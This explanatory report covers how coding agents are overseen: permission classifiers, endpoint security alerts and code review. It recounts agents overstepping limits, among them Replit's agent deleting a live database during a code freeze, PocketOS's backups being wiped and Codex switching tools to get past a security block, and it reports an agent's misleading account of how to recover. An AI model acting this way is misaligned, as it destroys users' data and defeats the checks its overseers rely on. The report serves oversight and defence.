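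In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change that was a net improvement.

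As with Anthropic's monitor, most flags can be false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tool calls exceed the task. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier catches about 8 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, which makes 40 false alarms. The precision is therefore

8 / (8 + 40) ≈ 0.17,

so about one flag in six is right. The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly matters here, because precision stays between 15% and 19% across the whole range from 9% to 30%. If only one call in 10,000 exceeds the task, however, precision falls to about 2%, and if 100 do, it rises to about two-thirds.

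In the same example, the first stage alone, with a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-positive rate of 8.5%, would catch about 9 of the 10 bad calls and raise around 850 false alarms. Adding the second stage would remove more than 800 of those false alarms but miss roughly one more bad call.

A false alarm does little harm while the agent is working, since the agent usually finds another way to do the job. It causes more trouble when a person has to deal with it. A security team that read the list of blocked actions would find about five harmless ones for each real case, and wouldn't see the two bad calls that got through. A developer who keeps seeing mistaken blocks may start approving blocked actions out of habit.

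### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

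This evidence comes from real work, unlike the study with paid testers, but the comparison is weaker. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's figure.

Anthropic designed these comparisons to test its own product, and published them as it was making auto mode the default. For part of the testing, it brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

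Independent evaluations are less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic checks let through most out-of-scope actions when the limits of the request were unclear.

Everyday requests often leave limits unclear. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder. The temporary files include `.env.old`, which looks like rubbish but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The user never said to keep it, so a classifier that has only the request and the command must guess whether the agent may delete it. The shop's ticket has the same problem because it describes a bug but doesn't specify which database to use. A developer can remove much of the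 doubt by adding a sentence about what the agent may touch, but has to think of the danger beforehand.

Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible, but the study suggests that the review must not be just another prompt in a long series.

### Overreach that people noticed through its damage

When no check stops an agent from exceeding its task, people may find out because something breaks. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and running software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

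Lemkin easily recognised that something was wrong, but the agent gave him unreliable guidance on what to do next. It told him that rolling back the database wouldn't restore the data, but he then recovered the data himself. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, and that claim is no more reliable as evidence.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would stop an agent from deleting a live database it can't reach, even if it misreads an instruction and nobody recognises the bad command.

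Damage can also happen too quickly for anyone to react. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how, in April 2026, an agent in the Cursor editor deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The hosting company's interface let a single call delete both without confirmation. PocketOS had to start rebuilding its data by hand. The deletion was practically certain to be detected, but not in time to prevent the loss.

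Amazon disputes that AI was at fault in another case, a December 2025 interruption to a system used by customers of its cloud division, AWS. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* cites a Financial Times report that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack, a technology news site, recounts that a senior employee told the Financial Times there had been two such outages and that they were "entirely foreseeable".

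Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Amazon says an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which explains how the agent was able to delete the environment. This doesn't establish whether anyone had asked for the deletion or would have approved it, and Amazon's statement includes neither the engineer's instruction nor the agent's commands.

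A similar dispute followed in March 2026. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail division had called a meeting about outages, some of them linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved code written by AI. Outsiders have no records they can use to check either account.

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which again relies on approval by a person. The Stack noted that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. But a colleague considering one request for access can judge it better than a developer facing a fiftieth prompt. The task is closer to reviewing a plan, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands.

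## Endpoint security software that sees coding agents as attackers

Company laptops usually carry endpoint detection software that can stop a command even after it has been approved. Because this software works outside the agent, it keeps working if a developer turns off approval prompts or installs an agent the company doesn't know about. Security firms wrote its rules to catch human intruders and their malware, and in 2026 several firms reported that coding agents were triggering those rules.

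### How a behavioural rule works

Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known malware. A behavioural rule looks for patterns of processes, commands and file access that attackers tend to produce. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) describe such a rule as a query that the software runs against every new record of activity. One public rule matches whenever the Windows program `certutil.exe` runs with the option `-encode`. Certutil manages security certificates, but attackers also use it to disguise data they are stealing.

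When a record matches a rule, the software either blocks the action or silently logs it for later analysis. The rule doesn't account for the reason behind an action, so an administrator who encodes a file for a good reason will also trigger it. If this happens often, the security team can add an exclusion so that the rule no longer matches in a listed circumstance, such as when a particular backup program performs the action.

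### One week of data from Sophos

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines the rules that agents and the programs they started set off on customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026. Sophos, which sells endpoint security software, counted unique machines so that one busy laptop couldn't dominate the figures. It then sorted the hits by tactic, the attacker's goal that each rule is meant to detect.

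| Tactic | What an attacker would be doing | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | Stealing passwords and keys | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution | Running malicious code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | Hiding from security software | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | Directing a machine from outside | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

Agents make network calls and start other programs all the time, and some of this looks like an attacker's activity. The silent hits therefore don't mean that outsiders were directing a third of the agents.

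Sophos doesn't report the total number of hits. The blocking percentages fit a total as low as 73, but also many larger ones. Sophos also doesn't report how many machines ran agents without setting off any rule, so a security team can't use the data to estimate how many alerts to expect per developer. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says the shift is not large yet.

The most common credential rule fires when a program uses Windows' encryption service to decrypt data that a browser has stored. In one case, Claude Code was operating a browser through a popular add-on, and the add-on decrypted the browser's data this way. Sophos thinks this was almost certainly harmless automation, but that the rule was right to fire because its purpose is to block that kind of access.

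In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website using certutil, a Windows tool that can fetch files, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried again a second later, and tried several more variations ten minutes after that. It then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool, and Sophos blocked that as well. Attackers like both tools because Windows already includes them. Switching tools after a block used to suggest a live intruder, since a simple script would fail.

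No intruder had set off the alert, and the installer was legitimate, but the agent may still have exceeded its task. Codex treated a security block as a technical fault and looked for a way past it. Sophos doesn't report what the user had asked for. Someone who wants Python installed may not care how the agent downloads it, but probably wouldn't approve of it trying one tool after another to get past the company's security software.

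### Figures from other security firms

Intezer, which sells automated alert handling, has published larger numbers. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that AI tools and agents accounted for about 73,000, or 0.43%. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose nearly eightfold (685%) between February and June.

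Intezer classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% as real attacks, or roughly 4,200 risks and 15 attacks. The attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came from a company's own agent.

The risks are more relevant to agents that exceed their task. Most of these risks involved agents running with approval prompts switched off. In one case, an agent that needed a single login token wrote every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file. In another, an AI code editor opened a tunnel from the user's machine to the public internet. Intezer found no malicious intent in either case.

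Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and sent 5.4% to a human analyst. A similar share, 5.8%, carried a genuine risk, but Fishbein doesn't report whether these were the same alerts, so the miss rate is unknown. Intezer also used its own judgement to decide which alerts were "noise", meaning legitimate activity. An agent that read the wrong database during ordinary development work could easily be classed as noise.

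CrowdStrike, another endpoint security company, has published a figure that is harder to interpret because the company describes it in two ways. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), an article promoting a product for monitoring agents, put the rate of leads from agents at 2.5 times the rate from people. A lead is a signal that the company's threat hunters may investigate. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that leads from agents had *grown* at 2.5 times the rate of leads from people, but leads from agents could grow that fast and still be rare. The company also describes an agent that tried to complete a data-sharing task by putting sensitive company files in a public file-sharing repository.

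### Two explanations for the same records

Even a thorough investigation may not settle what an alert means. In July 2026, Elastic examined a Mac running Claude Code with approval prompts bypassed. Programs running under the agent sent a username and password to a temporary web address and used a tunnel to make a service on the laptop reachable from the internet. They also installed a background job that kept the connection running after a restart.

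An intruder might do all this to keep control of a stolen machine, or a developer might do it to check a private dashboard of advertising spending remotely. Elastic reconstructed several days of activity and still considers both explanations possible. The user's prompt would probably have shown which was correct, but endpoint records don't normally contain it.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain the general problem with a short argument. They describe a running program *p* as a pair:

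x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is the program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. If an agent and an ordinary script have the same behaviour but different identities, a rule that uses only behaviour must treat them the same, so it either misses the agent or flags the script.

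The researchers tested this on one Windows machine with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. Two simple behavioural rules each flagged four of the harmless workloads, which were three scripts built to behave like agents and an ordinary software package installation. A detector that also checked which service a program contacted flagged none of the nine and found every agent in most runs. But the researchers had corrected this detector using some of the same workloads, and they accept that behavioural rules with more detail on timing might do better.

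Canale and Soulis wanted to know whether a program was an agent. It is harder to find out whether a known agent has exceeded its task. Suppose the same agent runs the same command against the same database in two sessions, but the user asked for it in only one. The records of behaviour and identity are the same for both sessions, so no rule that uses only those records can tell them apart.

### More alarms or weaker rules

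A security team can leave its rules unchanged and accept more alerts. How much of a problem this causes depends on how many it already gets. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports roughly 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and close to 1,000 for the largest, though some reports exceed 10,000. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were linked to real attacks, or about two to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation, which also seems to be true of most alerts about agents.

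*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that alert volumes often exceed what analysts can handle, leading to backlogs, late investigations and missed incidents. Sudden surges do the most damage. AI-related alerts are still too small a share of the total to overwhelm a typical team, but a company that gives agents to all its developers in one month could cause a surge.

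There is less evidence that analysts also judge each alert less accurately when they see too many. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) bases this claim on analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they were answering prompts rather than investigating alerts.

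Overloaded teams usually start with the alerts marked most severe. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, reports that nearly 2% of confirmed endpoint incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts, which he says most teams never review. Elsewhere in the article, he says instead that nearly 2% of those alerts were real incidents, which would imply far more missed attacks. The first version fits better with his estimate of about 50 missed threats a year at a company with 450,000 alerts. Schonberg works in marketing at Intezer, whose product investigates every alert, so the company benefits if customers worry about the ones they skip.

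The alternative is to relax the rules for agents. The Hacker News (2026) describes how a team can limit such exceptions to the agent's own processes, its working folder or downloads from reputable sites. A known agent that retries a download would then no longer trigger an alert, but the same command from an unknown program still would.

Such exceptions tend to outlive the reason for them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later, and maintainers kept them just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique. An ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's path by using the right filename. Companies' private exclusions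 may be better or worse maintained, but it is easier to add one during a flood of alerts than to work out years later whether it is safe to remove.

An outside attacker can use a detection rule's exception for Claude Code only by imitating or hijacking it, but the exception already covers Claude Code's own misbehaviour. Relaxing a rule this way therefore weakens detection more for a team that wants to catch misbehaving agents than for one that worries only about intruders.

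Sophos replies that some of this activity is risky whoever does it. It would adjust rules triggered by the odd formatting of an agent's commands, but keep rules that detect actions such as decrypting browser passwords or adding programs that run at startup. Elastic likewise warns analysts not to close a serious alert just because Claude or Cursor started the process. This advice is persuasive because a coding agent seldom needs a user's saved passwords, and a block usually just delays the developer. But credential access made up more than half of Sophos's blocking hits, so a company that follows the advice will still get many of the alarms it wanted to avoid.

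A company can reduce these alerts by changing how its agents run. The Hacker News suggests using managed settings to disable the mode that skips approval prompts. Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* flags agents started in such a mode. Since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions begin that way, a company would be better off banning the mode before turning on the alert.

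Fishbein also recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, away from real credentials. This limits the damage an agent can do, but it may hide the agent from the sensor. In Canale and Soulis's test, every detector missed an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine that runs on Windows, because the agent's processes were invisible from outside. A company that isolates its agents may need a second sensor inside the container or virtual machine.

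### What endpoint sensors cannot judge

Neither the loosened session check nor the live query at the online shop looks much like an intrusion. For the session check, the endpoint sensor would at most have recorded a program writing to a source file. A safe version of the same line would have produced the same kind of record, and behavioural rules don't analyse the code itself.

The sensor may not get much detail about the edit either. Canale and Soulis point out that agents can edit files within their own process, without starting a shell. SentinelOne's product chief goes further in *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), claiming that traditional endpoint tools can't see activity inside agent platforms at all. But he has a competing product to sell, and the alerts from Sophos and Elastic show that endpoint tools do see many of the programs agents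 start.

The sensor would be more likely to record the live query, because the agent ran it as a command. But developers query databases all day, and the credential rules that Sophos describes wouldn't apply, because the password came from a text file in the project, not from a browser or Windows' password store. An endpoint rule that flags laptops connecting to the live database would catch the query, like the rule the shop could apply to its database log, but it would also flag every query that a developer had good reason to run.

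## Experiments on whether code reviewers notice security flaws

Whoever reviews the pull request has to catch the shop's loosened session check. Several experiments have measured how often reviewers spot security flaws planted by researchers, and two large open-source projects have enough history to compare the flaws that reviewers caught with those they missed.

### What reviewers read and what they look for

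Code review normally takes place in a web tool, without a meeting. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) describes the usual steps. A developer uploads the changed files with a description, and the tool notifies the other developers who will review them. The reviewers compare the old and new versions side by side and comment on particular lines. The developer responds with a new version, and this continues until the reviewers approve the change or the developer abandons it.

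Reviewers read varying amounts of code at a time. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) examined developers' posts about AI-generated code. One post describes colleagues who refuse to review pull requests of 500 lines or more, and another mentions AI-written pull requests of 1,000 to 2,000 lines.

Few reviewers think about security unprompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners what kinds of issues they focus on, without mentioning security. Nine named security, while 23 named performance. After the survey brought up vulnerabilities, 111 said they always consider security. Some of them may well do so, but that is easy to say when asked, so the unprompted answers are probably a better guide to an ordinary review.

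Most respondents accepted responsibility for security in principle. Among them, 126 agreed that it was their job to look for vulnerabilities during review, and 166 agreed that developers should ensure an application's security. In longer interviews with ten developers, however, seven assumed that another team or another part of the system took care of security. A front-end developer thought it was more a matter for the back end. The only interviewee with a security background also assumed that another part of the system had already dealt with it.

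Only 21 of the 182 respondents said that security experts review their changes, so often nobody but the reviewer checks them for security. Only 43 felt that their project's leaders gave developers credit for checking security in review, so a reviewer who spends extra time on it may get no credit.

### A textbook flaw and a less familiar one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested reviewers who knew that the study was about code review but not that it was about security. Improper input validation means that a program uses outside data without checking that it is safe. The 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a system for managing employees' holidays.

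The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two flaws. In one, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, so an attacker could enter database commands in place of an ID. This is called SQL injection, and most security textbooks cover it. In the other, employees could buy extra days of holiday, and the program accepted negative numbers, so someone who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Both flaws have the same cause and a similar fix, and participants could see all the code they needed to find either one.

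After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was. Anyone who had missed it could look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

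The paper reports that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the negative number, but this is a ratio of odds. The odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. They were 52/28, or 1.86, for the SQL injection and 14/52, or 0.27, for the negative number, a ratio of 6.9. The detection rate was only about three times as high.

The warning helped nearly half of the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection, so many of them knew about this kind of flaw but hadn't been looking for it. It helped only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative number. Some of the others said they hadn't paid enough attention. Eight had found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also put in the code and took it for the vulnerability.

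Braz and colleagues included the ordinary bug to check that participants were making an effort, and 76 of the 146 found it. Finding the bug was not significantly linked to finding the security flaw, so reviewers who are good at catching ordinary bugs may be no better than others at catching vulnerabilities.

The invoice page's failure to check whose invoice it is showing is more like the negative number flaw than SQL injection, because no single line of code looks wrong.

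### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

If inattention explains some of the misses, a reminder should help. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 participants, 106 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. They reviewed a 160-line change that let users register for a website, and this time every participant's code contained the same two flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break.

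Some participants got no special instructions. The rest learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and received a definition of a vulnerability. Some participants in this second group also got a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a short one with seven items that all applied to this change. Both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
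|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues summarise this as an eightfold increase in the chance of detection, but the figure is again a ratio of odds. The detection rate roughly tripled for MD5. For the logged password it rose about fifteenfold, from 3% to 46%, but the 3% represents a single reviewer, who worked at a bank that warns staff about this mistake. The absolute rates are more useful. Even among reviewers who knew to look for security problems, about half missed the logged password and roughly four in ten missed MD5.

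The checklists made no significant difference. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the participants' explanations suggest why a large one is unlikely. Several hadn't known that MD5 was unsafe, and one had considered it a good choice. A checklist can remind reviewers to check how a program protects passwords, but it can't help much if they believe an unsafe method is safe.

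Adding a sentence about security to every review request would take almost no effort and is well worth trying, but the benefit may not last. Participants read the instruction once, just before a single review, but a developer who sees it on every pull request may soon stop noticing it, as people do with approval prompts. Every participant received code with flaws in it, so the experiment also can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause in safe code.

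### Flaws that got past Chromium OS's reviewers

Experiments can test only a few flaws at a time. To cover a wider range, Paul and colleagues studied code reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source version of the system that runs on Google's Chromebooks and a project that requires review of every change. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that turned out to contain one.

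This is a case-control study, so the researchers collected the flaws that reviewers caught separately from the flaws they missed. Comparing the mix of flaws in the two groups shows which types are relatively hard to catch. The totals, 516 caught flaws out of 890, don't show how often reviewers catch flaws, because they depend on how many flaws the researchers collected for each group.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
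|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of simultaneous tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of something after it has expired or been released | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

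Reviewers did well on flaws they could recognise from a few lines, such as the use of a dangerous function whose name an experienced programmer will know. They did badly when they had to run the code or understand how distant parts of the program fit together. The missing invoice check belongs in the access-control row, and the shop's loosened session check has a similar effect, since it lets in people who should have to log in again.

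The way the researchers collected the data may exaggerate the contrast. They found the flaws that reviewers caught by searching review comments for 105 keywords, such as "overflow" and "race", and then reading the results. This would miss comments that described a flaw in other words. The flaws that reviewers missed came from the project's list of fixed security bugs, which leaves out any that nobody has discovered. However, the keywords included "permission" and "privilege", so the search should have found many comments about access control. Gaps in the search seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as eight against 58.

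Paul and colleagues also looked for other differences between the two groups. The best predictor was the number of directories a change touched. The more it touched, the more likely reviewers were to miss the flaw. They were more likely to catch a flaw in a change meant to fix a bug, perhaps because a known bug makes people suspicious. Reviewers with more experience of reviewing missed more, which surprised the researchers, but this may only be because projects give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes.

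### Why more reviewers can go with more vulnerabilities

An analysis of 159,254 code reviews from the open-source Chromium browser and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release found that files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size. This seems to contradict what open-source developers often say, that with enough people looking at the code, somebody will notice every bug.

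It doesn't follow that the extra reviewers did any harm. Projects don't assign reviewers at random, and a difficult or sensitive file will probably attract both more reviewers and more flaws. Suppose that a project has 2,000 files, and that having many reviewers halves the risk of a vulnerability in every kind of file:

| | Vulnerable files with few reviewers | Vulnerable files with many reviewers |
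|---|---|---|
| Simple files | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Difficult files | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All files | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

In these made-up numbers, files with many reviewers are more than twice as likely to be vulnerable overall, even though reviewers help with every kind of file, because most of the reviewers are working on the difficult files. Accounting for file size removes only part of this problem, because a short file that checks passwords can be riskier than a long one that lists button labels. Outsiders who hunt for vulnerabilities also search sensitive files harder, so they find more of the flaws there.

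Extra reviewers could still do some harm if each assumes that another has checked the security, as the interviews with developers suggest they might. To separate this effect from the others, a project would have to assign the number of reviewers at random. In the Chromium OS data, the number of reviewers made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for other features of the review.

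If each reviewer has a 21% chance of noticing a flaw like the negative number of days, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 38% with two reviewers and 51% with three. The real gain from adding reviewers is probably smaller, because colleagues tend to miss the same things.

It seems to matter more who the reviewers are. In the Chromium browser, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously reviewed fixes for vulnerabilities. According to research that Braz and colleagues cite, only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concern a possible security flaw.

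### Do people review AI-written code more carefully?

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in a pull request written by AI than in one written by a person. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would withhold approval from an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. They were also twice as likely to pause a review of an AI's change as a person's because it was unclear who was responsible for the code.

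People may review code differently from how they describe it in a survey. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers added faults to it and falsely labelled some sections as generated by an AI tool. They varied which participants saw the label on a given section.

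Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex sections. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, which Khojah and colleagues used to measure thoroughness, didn't change. The researchers didn't count the faults participants found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped them find more.

Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI author. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made people more likely to accept incorrect revisions. If this holds for security flaws too, a company would gain more by keeping its agents' changes simple than by marking them as AI-written.

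*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) found some bias against AI. The researchers gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals two possible fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. AI models had written all the fixes, but after participants had chosen one, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the pair. Some then switched to the supposedly human fix, though most ignored who had written each one. The study measured preferences between two fixes that both passed their tests, and didn't ask anyone to find a planted flaw.

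*From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study of how developers work with AI assistants, provides the closest thing to a detection rate for AI-written code. In just two of its 14 coding sessions, the participant caught a security issue that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed immediately that the AI's code accepted any user ID sent with a request without checking it, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were other security concerns, and it raised one the participant hadn't thought of.

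The other 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Two out of 14 is 14%, but with so few sessions the true rate could be from about 4% to 40%. The participants were also building something with the AI's help, which is a different job from reviewing a finished pull request. Still, the rate is similar to those in the two experiments by Braz and her colleagues, among reviewers who had no instructions about security and were shown a vulnerability other than SQL injection.

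None of these studies measured how many reviewers noticed a known vulnerability in an agent's pull request. The best available detection rates come from 2021 and 2022 studies that used code the researchers wrote themselves.

### How far the results apply to a company's own reviewers

A company's reviewers could do better than the participants in these experiments because they know their own code, face the consequences if they miss a flaw, and can ask the author what a line is for. A developer who had worked on the shop's login system for years might remember why sessions expire after 30 minutes and wonder why the new code ignores the time of day.

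Other differences gave the participants an advantage over real reviewers. They had volunteered to review one small, self-contained change, and the researchers excluded people who had skipped or skimmed the task. A real reviewer may have several larger changes waiting, and the code that would reveal the flaw may be in a file that the pull request doesn't touch. Automated reviewers may catch some flaws that people miss.

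The flaws in the experiments were also standard types, based on examples in a public catalogue. When the researchers asked two security engineers to review the code from the second experiment, each found both flaws. A company could send its most sensitive changes to security engineers, although most of the developers in the 2022 survey had no expert reviewing their work.

Nobody had tried to disguise the flaws in these studies. A person or agent who plants a vulnerability can choose a kind that reviewers tend to overlook and make it look like ordinary code. The Chromium OS results show how much detection depends on the type of flaw, even when the flaws are, as far as anyone knows, honest mistakes. Detection rates should therefore be lower for deliberate flaws than for accidental ones under the same conditions, though these studies can't show by how much.

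The code author's explanation may also matter. Iannone and colleagues found that people preferred fixes that made it clear how they removed the vulnerability. That preference is reasonable, but coding agents write fluent explanations even for their mistakes. A busy reviewer might accept the shop agent's remark about clock differences without working out what comparing dates will do.

If somebody reviews the loosened check, the chance of catching it before release is roughly the chance that they recognise the problem. If reviewers notice this flaw about as often as the negative number of days (21%), the change would get through about four times out of five. The shop could test its own reviewers by adding known flaws to a few test changes, blocking those changes from release, and counting how many flaws the reviewers catch.

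## Reviewing and scanning code that agents write in bulk

Participants in the review experiments had one small change to read, but companies that use coding agents need people to read far more. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write at least 82.6% of new code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so an average change was about as likely to cause an incident as before.

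Anthropic's merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September (Anthropic, 2026). The second figure looks like a peak, since *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart with about 17,000 a day in early September and 30,401 on the 9th. Reviewing 17,000 changes a day at ten minutes each would take more than 350 people working full-time.

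Anthropic no longer has people review all the code it merges, about 80% of which Claude writes. In February, its risk report still described people reviewing code before it entered the shared codebases. Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that it now reserves human review for regulated or critical code and relies on automated reviewers for much of the rest. Salesforce, a business software company, says the same pressure on code review is eroding its "second-pair-of-eyes guarantee".

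### How often people review agents' pull requests

The main public collection of agents' work is AIDev, which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), 21,799 of these came from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code, so any average over the subset mostly reflects how people treat Codex's work.

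Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who reviewed these pull requests. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. Recalculated as shares of all pull requests, their counts are:

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | People, the same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
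| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed agents' work almost exactly as often as each other's. The review rate for agents' pull requests in the first column is low, at fewer than one in six, because many of the projects that use agents do little recorded review.

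However, the human reviews differed in content. In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also had to count remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so the table overstates how often people wrote a substantive review of the code. But a maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting.

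The measured rate of human review depends heavily on what counts as review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also uses AIDev, but only the 11,048 closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 61% of them. Only 11% had no comment from a person, but any human comment counted as review.

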